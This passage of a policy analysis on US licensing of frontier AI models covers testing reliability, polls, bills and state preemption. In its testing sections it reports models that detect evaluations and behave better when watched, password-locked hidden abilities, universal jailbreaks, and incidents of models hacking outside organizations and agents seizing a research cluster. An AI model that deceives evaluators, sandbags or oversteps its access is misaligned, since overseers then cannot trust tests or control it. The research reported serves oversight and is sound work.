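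The case for requiring approval is stronger for open models, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Opponents answer that Americans can download Chinese open models anyway. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An American licence requirement wouldn't stop the release of such a model, but it could still delay the spread of an ability that no foreign open model has yet. Even a few months would give defenders time to prepare.

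Senator Schiff's main argument is that competition undermines voluntary safeguards. In October he said there was "just too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for them to last, MeriTalk reports. A company that takes longer over safety can lose ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, supports his point. Since April 2025 it has let the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The Financial Times reported that same month that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Schiff also points to social media, where he says Congress left the companies to regulate themselves and failed.

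Any rule that bound all competitors, such as a testing mandate or a duty of care, would relieve this pressure. The argument therefore supports legislation in general more than it supports licensing. Officials afraid of losing to China would also have a reason to approve models too quickly.

### The case against approval

Delay can hurt people who would have benefited from a model. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a polling report, summarizes the sceptics' view that AI is already speeding up drug discovery, widening access to legal and medical expertise and helping small businesses do the work of large ones. In cybersecurity a delay could be dangerous, because a model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them. Regulators could reduce this danger by letting hospitals, power companies and other defenders use a model during its review, much as Anthropic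 gave selected partners early access to Mythos.

A queue for approval would hurt newcomers more than established companies. During a 90-day review, a large developer can keep selling its older, approved models. A start-up whose only product is under review has nothing to sell, and its investors may not wait. The compute threshold exempts most small firms, but it doesn't help a new company that reaches the frontier. Congress could put first-time applicants at the front of the queue and set a firm deadline for decisions.

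Large companies may also influence the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the administration's testing framework in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. A White House official replied that many more companies were involved. Regulators routinely consult industry and often learn something useful, but here outsiders could not compare the draft with the final version because the administration published neither. Five Democratic senators, including Schiff, wrote to ask for details.

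The same secrecy makes the power easier to misuse for political ends. Conner, whose article calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because it tests American models. Opponents of licensing can reasonably say that a president who already holds back releases informally should not get a statute that lets him refuse them outright. Supporters can reply that the informal power exists anyway, and that a statute could force officials to publish their criteria, give reasons and defend them in court. A well-drafted licence would be harder to abuse than the arrangement of summer 2026, though a vague one could be worse.

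The last objection is that foreign rivals would not have to apply for approval. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears giving China an advantage. Congress could require approval for any model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based, but it couldn't control what Chinese companies build or sell elsewhere. This objection is much stronger against limits on training than against approval before release. While a developer waited for approval, its engineers could keep using the model and training the next one, so the country would lose some revenue but little research progress.

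### Can the tests support a legal decision?

A licensing official needs tests that show how a model will behave after release, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well during it and differently with customers. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

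Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as sabotage or hiding information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers altered that belief, they found that models took fewer covert actions if they suspected a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

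Apollo ran into this problem in early 2026, when Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to test. According to Anthropic's safety report, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. Under a licensing law, an official would then have had to refuse a model that might have been harmless or approve it without Apollo's assessment.

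#### The choice of method

Evaluation awareness mainly undermines tests of a model's conduct, but tests of its abilities can also mislead, because the result depends on how hard the evaluator tries to draw those abilities out. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to reveal it without the password. Better prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only further training revealed the best-hidden ability. An evaluator who is allowed to prompt a model but not retrain it could therefore pass a dangerous one.

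The choice of test could decide whether a model gets a licence. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 difficult questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. An official relying on that test might well have refused o3 a licence.

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks in a laboratory that resemble steps in making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the participants who could use AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. An official relying on this trial might have approved every model in it.

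Both results can be right, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect. So few people finished in either group that one or two more successes would have changed the comparison, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about current ones. A regulator with a 90-day deadline could hardly run a trial like this for every new model, and would probably have to rely on written tests.

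#### What outside evaluators have found

Outside evaluators find flaws that developers miss. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with another attack could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

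The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its staff found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, in every system they tested. But these jailbreaks are getting harder to find. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

These examples make a good case for outside testing, but they can't show how often it succeeds, because companies and institutes choose which findings to publish and nobody outside knows how many dangerous flaws the evaluators missed. The examples also mostly concern security and safeguards, where a successful attack is easy to recognize. Developers can fix a missing safeguard in a day, but nobody has a comparable fix for a model that deceives its evaluators.

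#### How accurate would a test have to be?

Suppose developers apply for licences for 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. These error rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. On average, the test would stop 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about two-thirds of refusals would be mistakes.

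That could still be worthwhile. If each mistake costs $500 million, which is what the hypothetical developer might lose in 90 days without revenue, the mistakes cost $950 million a year. To justify that, stopping the dangerous models would have to prevent about $1.1 billion of expected harm per model, before counting users' losses. This is close to the $1 billion threshold that most of the bills set for a catastrophe. Even an inaccurate test might pay for itself if a model could help start an epidemic, but it would not if the model might only cause ordinary fraud.

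Current tests can support refusing approval when they show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. They are much weaker grounds for telling the public that a model is safe. If Congress required approval, the certificate should state only that the model passed the named tests, so that customers would not mistake it for a general guarantee of safety.

### Is release the right moment?

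A government check required only for release would not have prevented several of the year's most serious incidents, because they happened before any release. The Hugging Face breach came from an internal evaluation. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, and CBS News reported another Anthropic hacking incident, the fourth of its kind, in September. Wiblin wants Congress to ask for the full story of an incident in which he says a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster.

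Release still matters because it gives millions of strangers access to a model. Someone who wants to use a model to make a pathogen usually can't do so before then. A check before release is therefore well suited to preventing misuse by customers, but loss of control and theft of the model's weights can happen earlier.

King also suggests that the finished model might one day stop being the right thing to regulate, because its behaviour depends partly on how customers modify and deploy it. A licence that examined only the developer's version would miss these effects.

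#### Checks before internal use

A law can't forbid all internal use until a model passes its tests, because running the tests is internal use. Congress could instead let developers run a new model in a contained environment and require a check before they gave it internet access, let it change the company's code, or let it do research without human review. The inspector would mostly examine the containment and monitoring. This is easier than predicting a model's behaviour, because an engineer can try to get data out of a sealed network without relying on the model to behave as it normally would.

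The rule would be harder to enforce than one covering releases, because outsiders can see when a company launches a product but not what its engineers are doing. The government would need inspectors inside the company or would have to rely on its records and whistleblowers. The rule could also slow ordinary work, because a developer produces many versions of a model during training and would not know which needed another check. A sensible rule would require a new check only after a large gain in ability or a change in what the model may do on its own.

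#### Checks before training

Before training, officials would have no model to assess, but they could check whether a developer had secured its data centres and had a credible plan for testing. This check would prevent some thefts and make companies prepare earlier.

Wiblin wants much more than a check. He argues that companies need time to study their models while they are around human level, because AI might fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If he is right, licensing releases would not cover the most important activity, which is automating AI research. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are less certain about the pace, but they say California will have to respond to the possibility of AI automating its own development.

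The evidence for such rapid progress is disputed, and a rule that slowed all training would be far more burdensome than one that delayed a few launches. Checking containment before internal use seems the better first step because it addresses incidents that have already happened and doesn't require Congress to predict when AI research will be automated.

### Who wants approval?

The White House opposes a general approval requirement in law. In its March 2026 framework, it asked Congress to rely on existing industry regulators rather than create a single body to make rules for AI (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). That would exclude the new regulator in Schiff's MONITOR Act. The administration's actions in June were much stricter than this position suggests.

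Senator Ted Cruz's position has changed the most. At an earlier Senate hearing, he treated even testing regimes as unnecessary at best and called guidance documents "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP. By September 2026, he was negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar over a power to block unsafe models. Klobuchar also insisted on testing with government experts. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would make testing compulsory but leave licensing to a later Congress. None of the three has clearly endorsed requiring approval before every release.

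OpenAI has changed its position more than once, so legislators would be unwise to treat any company's current view as permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to Congress in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, reports that Altman told a hearing in Trump's second term that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous", and guesses that he was adapting to the political mood. In June 2026 the company proposed compulsory testing by CAISI, which would have no power to block a release.

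Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but its draft bill would make officials persuade a judge first. Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November went further by including safety thresholds that companies must meet. In September, Meta signed the voluntary accord, which requires no approval. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which leaves the choice with Meta.

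Americans for Responsible Innovation has concentrated on demands other than a licence. Its president, Brad Carson, said in June that restricting state lawmakers would be "a generational mistake", MeriTalk reports. The group has also asked for systematic checks on whether companies keep their promises.

Free-market institutes disagree about how much regulation is acceptable. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects some members of Congress to want heavy-handed rules and hopes a veto threat will steer Congress towards a light-touch law. Reason Foundation wants rules to follow demonstrated risks. King, at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensing verifiers and letting the Commerce Department intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

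Legal scholars and researchers have mostly backed measures weaker than a licence. King reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the June draft of the Great American AI Act "net-negative as written" but the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Daniel Ho called for reports of harm and testing before release, also without requiring a licence.

### What does the public want?

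Polls find large majorities in favour of more regulation, but few pollsters have asked about licensing in words that match a bill. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, covers 2,000 adults. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The last column of the table shows the legal duty closest to each question.

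| Poll | Wording | Result | Closest legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | Whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public" | 76% yes, 12% no | A licence, with the burden of proof on the developer |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "Which approach to reviewing advanced AI models would you prefer?" | 65% required review, 22% voluntary review | Submitting to government testing |
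| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "Do you support or oppose formal safety review for advanced AI models?" | 65% support, 19% oppose | Unclear, since the question doesn't say what happens after a bad result |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | 59% support, 23% oppose | Testing by agreement with companies |

The Demand Progress question is the closest to licensing, but it doesn't mention cost or delay. Just before it, the pollsters asked whether AI could help develop weapons or blackmail users, which probably made people more cautious. The AI Policy Institute gave arguments on both sides before the last two questions in the table, and support was lower. It recruited people through online panels that anyone can join, so its 4.2-point margin of error understates the uncertainty.

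In the same poll, support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's depended on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was mandatory safeguards, only 21% chose the ban. Many people who support a strict proposal may just want something stricter than current law. Voters under 35 were less keen on required review, with 50% in favour.

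Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of 1,690 adults would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". This describes a power to stop a model more than a licence, because it applies only after a risk has been found. When officials and companies disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the companies and 35% weren't sure. 43% said that the industry's own proposals mainly benefit the companies, which suggests that some of the public would be receptive to the argument about incumbents.

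The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% put staying ahead first. Later that month, 86% of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such standards could mean anything from an audit to a minimum test score, so this figure doesn't show support for government approval either.

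The parties differ less on AI than on most subjects. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. But strong opinions don't necessarily decide votes. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, while only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. That poll ended in early June, before the Hugging Face breach, so the 6% figure may have risen since.

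### Middle positions

#### Disclosure first, testing later

Congress could begin with disclosure and audits and add testing once evaluators know more. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits, according to Saxena. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure would produce evidence while Congress waits to require testing.

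The danger is that Congress never takes the later step of requiring tests. It could avoid this by putting the testing duty in the same statute, with a starting date two years away that an agency could postpone once if it explained why the tests weren't ready. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act does almost the reverse. IAPP reports that it would require tests before release but make incident reporting voluntary. Officials might then know a good deal about a new model but much less about what went wrong after its launch.

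#### Approval for a few named dangers

A narrower licence would apply only to dangers that officials can describe and test for, such as substantial help with biological or nuclear weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure. Mitt Romney's 2024 bill had a similar scope. The government has classified knowledge in these fields that developers lack, and the possible harm is large enough to justify some mistaken refusals. A short list of dangers would also give officials less room to punish a company for its politics.

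This approach leaves out loss of control, which may be the most serious danger and the one that tests measure least reliably. Congress could address it by requiring containment checks before internal use. It could also apply the licence to open models first. Developers who give their work away would have some reason to object to the burden, but nobody can reverse their releases, whereas a later order can still shut down a closed model.

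#### Approval that expires

Congress could also make an approval requirement expire after a fixed period unless lawmakers renewed it. Both sides would then have to argue from experience, and a failed system would not continue just because Congress had not repealed it. The bills already use expiry dates for other purposes. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked certain state laws for only three years unless Congress extended the ban.

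A temporary law would have to last long enough to produce results. If a five-year law took 18 months to take effect, as most of the SAFE AI Act would, officials would have less than three and a half years of decisions to show Congress when the renewal debate began. Companies might also delay their riskiest releases until the law expired.

Congress can let a law lapse by accident, as it did in October 2025 with the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. If an approval law lapsed this way, a developer whose application was still under review could immediately release its model without approval. A clause keeping the approval requirement in force for applications already filed would prevent this.

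## What would it take for one of these bills to become law?

The first obstacle to passing an approval law is that every pending bill lapses in early January 2027. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text days later, but the bill gets a new number, its co-sponsors have to sign on again, and the committees have to start over.

Saxena reports that in September, Representative Jay Obernolte wanted a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI package ready for a House vote in December. LegiScan still lists the bill as pending in committee. Even if both chambers passed it in the last days of December, President Trump could block it by leaving it unsigned. Once Congress has adjourned, he cannot return the bill to it, so Congress cannot override him.

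### The votes in the new Congress

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Republicans will hold at least 173 House seats, and three were still undecided on 1 December. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
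|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | None |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have pushed for action. But they don't all want the same law. Blackburn's draft would override state rules, and many Democrats oppose overriding them, so a bill that wins her vote might lose some of theirs.

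Democrats have two ways around the 60-vote rule, but neither helps much because Trump could veto the resulting bill. They could abolish the rule by a simple majority, or they could use a budget bill, which needs only 51 votes. Senate rules exclude provisions from budget bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, and that would probably exclude a testing or licensing duty.

### What the president has said

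Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and prefers voluntary commitments, MeriTalk reported in October. His administration has also opposed binding state rules. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

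Those duties are much milder than a licence. If the White House wouldn't accept them from Utah, it seems unlikely to welcome the MONITOR Act. But in its March framework it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and only a statute can reliably displace state laws. Trump might therefore sign a bill with some binding duties if it also overrode state laws, but he would have little reason to sign one that imposed strict tests and left those laws in place.

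Wiblin thinks a veto override would be "pretty hard to achieve" at today's level of concern, unless the sponsors weakened the rules so much that they were of little use. He guesses that changing Trump's mind or finding the votes for an override would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach.

### Where the main proposals stand

This was the position in the first days of December 2026.

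| Proposal | Stage | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees since 23 July; Trahan is revising it | Both parties |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced around the start of December | Schiff, a Democrat |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Both parties |
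| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers in September | Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat |
| Senate bill on a duty of care | Not introduced; talks stalled in September | Negotiators from both parties |

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Its bipartisan support is now in doubt because Obernolte hasn't accepted Representative Lori Trahan's changes and, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, she may go ahead without him. She could then pass the bill in a Democratic House, but she would still need at least four Republicans in the Senate, and Obernolte's support would help persuade them.

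The same law firm's survey also lists a "SAFE AI Act" in a framework from Senator Mark Warner. That is a separate proposal for testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so a report that the "SAFE AI Act" has advanced could be about either proposal.

### Which committee is in charge?

A large AI bill can stall because it covers subjects that belong to several committees. Before its sponsors split it up, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Even the FRONTIER Act has gone to both Energy and Commerce and, for some provisions, Science.

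One remedy would be a special committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues write that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't taken a position.

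A special committee might not speed anything up. House select committees usually hold hearings and write reports, and can't send a bill to the floor unless the House gives them that power. Without it, Energy and Commerce would still have to approve the FRONTIER Act. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members, has no formal power over bills either. But two of its three chairs, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, sponsor the SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and the caucus gives them colleagues to recruit as supporters.

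### The defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorization bill every year for half a century, so members try to attach other measures to it. A president who dislikes one provision can block it only by vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly over a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode the veto.

The important AI provisions about to be added to this year's bill concern chips. On 3 December, Banking Committee chair Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding three measures to the final text, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

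- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and aims to stop Chinese firms from using them remotely in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips.

Eastland reports that the first ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues had described the updated version as permanent. None of the three proposals would require a developer to test a model or get approval to release it.

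Still, the new chip measures show how the defence bill could carry a testing mandate. Negotiators accepted provisions from outside the armed services committees only after the leaders responsible for the subject had agreed. A testing mandate would probably need the same consent from the committees that oversee the Commerce Department, so using the defence bill would help more with a slow floor schedule than with a hostile committee chair. The defence bill also gives lobbyists a late chance to have a measure removed. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House succeeded in removing the Gain AI Act, an earlier chip bill. The new measures advanced after a scandal in November over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy.

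The next defence bill will come in 2027, when Democrats chair the committees. Wiblin's main suggestion for must-pass bills is proper funding for CAISI. Congress would agree to that far more easily than to a power to block a release, and any testing mandate would need the money anyway.

### The price of agreement

Large developers and many Republicans want one national rule, but few of them want strict federal duties for their own sake. Many Democrats want those duties but don't want to give up state laws. The two sides have therefore bargained over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

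Congress first tried preemption without offering anything in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year, House Republican leaders failed to get preemption into the defence bill.

Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued, but it can still make state lawmakers nervous. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends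 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

Legislators meanwhile began to offer safety duties in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* explains that Blackburn's March draft paired what she called "one federal rulebook for AI" with a duty of care. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' September proposal made a similar trade and would also have overridden state laws.

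#### The June draft

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposed a three-year ban on states enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The clause wasn't limited to frontier models or catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could displace all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office said the clause would also apply to a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

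The outside assessments that the draft offered in return would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to renew both parts of the deal.

The draft's proposed freeze on state AI laws drew a hostile reaction. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, and its president said the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Charlie Bullock argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft's "sweeping preemption" made it harmful overall.

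#### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

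The July text is narrower overall than the June draft but stricter on licensing. The June draft left alone state laws on the "deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI products, so a state could have argued that it could still require approval before release. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), bars states from requiring a developer to obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The bill creates no federal approval requirement in its place, so if Congress passed that version, no government in the United States could routinely require a developer to get approval on those grounds.

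The clause also bars state rules in the closed areas for "an AI model" of any size, while the bill's duties begin at 10^26 training operations. A state apparently couldn't require a safety plan for catastrophic risks from a small, efficient model that the bill's own duties don't cover.

The word "new" is also a problem. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes, but two of those take effect before any federal bill could pass. California could argue that its obligations aren't new. Congress could avoid a lawsuit by naming the statutes it means to displace.

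#### Proposals that leave stricter state laws alone

Trahan's summary of 19 November would reverse the clause through "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Schiff's MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place.

A federal floor would disappoint companies that wanted a single rule, because states could still set stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork of state laws it has now. The trade group's economist counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. He estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on his assumption of faster AI adoption.

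The two sides may be closer on catastrophic risk than on AI in general. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Fiefia said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep subjects such as fraud and children's safety. Butler said that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that a common standard would then follow. On those terms, a strong enough federal law would leave the states little reason to add to it, and the industry would get the uniform rule it wants, though that rule would be strict.

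### A ceiling and a floor applied to three state laws

The table assumes that Congress passes the FRONTIER Act's July duties and that a court lets the ceiling displace the existing statutes, as the sponsors intend.

| State law | Under a federal ceiling | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The federal 72-hour deadline replaces the 15-day deadline for incident reports, and the state can't shorten it | The federal 72-hour deadline applies, but California can adopt the 48 hours that Governor Newsom's experts recommend |
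| New York's RAISE Act | Federal duties replace the state's published frameworks and 72-hour reports | New York can keep any part that is stricter than the federal duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The federal compliance audit replaces the state audit due from 2028 | Illinois can keep its audit where it asks for more |

The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor makes only a modest difference to existing state laws, because the federal duties are as strict or stricter in several places. It matters more for what states may do next. A ceiling would probably block the independent testing that Newsom's experts want, because that testing counts as outside assessment, while a floor would allow it.

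If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide which law is "more protective". Suppose a state requires incident reports within 48 hours but counts loss of control only when it injures someone. Its deadline is stricter than the federal one, but its definition is weaker. A court comparing the laws line by line could keep the deadline and discard the definition, while a court comparing them as a whole might keep or discard both. New York's 72-hour deadline is even harder to judge because it is the same as the federal one.

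### Which duties have support in both parties?

The Senate's 99-to-1 vote is the clearest recorded evidence, and it shows only that senators wouldn't accept a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them. Support for particular duties has to be judged from sponsorship and statements, which carry much less political risk than a vote.

Disclosure and incident reporting have the broadest backing. The FRONTIER Act, which includes both, has Republican and Democratic sponsors, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has included prompt incident reporting in her own framework. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure in September that would have had the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Wiblin sees signs of possible supermajorities for incident reporting, whistleblower protections and kill switches,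 though he is more confident about tighter export controls and protection for model weights.

A power to stop a dangerous model has sponsors in both parties too, and Republican leaders were willing to negotiate over one in September.

Hawley and Representatives Celeste Maloy and Mike Lawler are Republican sponsors of mandatory testing. Their support makes the idea bipartisan, but it is well short of the 11 Republican senators needed to override a veto.

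Licensing has much less support. The MONITOR Act comes from a Democrat, and Hawley asks only for advice on licensing in his current bill. Mitt Romney's 2024 proposal for something close to a licence had sponsors from both parties, but he has left the Senate. The strictest ideas come mainly from the left. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both AI self-improvement and superintelligence.

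The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator. He wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. He would be unlikely to vote for a bill that overrode his law while requiring little more than disclosure.

### Predictions and timing

Published predictions about these bills are mostly qualitative. In November, Wiblin made predictions about the 60 Senate votes and the veto. Crowell & Moring wrote on 18 November that bipartisan interest could create opportunities for legislation, but that divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Neither gave a probability or named a bill.

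The measures most likely to pass first are therefore those that Trump can accept or that are attached to a larger bill, such as chip controls, money for CAISI and perhaps incident reporting. A disclosure law that preempts state laws could pass if enough Democrats accepted preemption, but they have less reason to after winning both chambers. A testing mandate or licensing requirement would need Trump's consent or a large group of Republicans willing to defy him.

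Even a successful bill would take effect slowly. Suppose Congress added the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act's testing duty to the December 2027 defence bill without changing their start dates. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders immediately, but the hypothetical developer with $6 billion in revenue would have until December 2028 to publish its safety framework. The government's tests would become compulsory around June 2029, five months after the next president takes office, and that president's appointees could decide how hard the tests are to pass.
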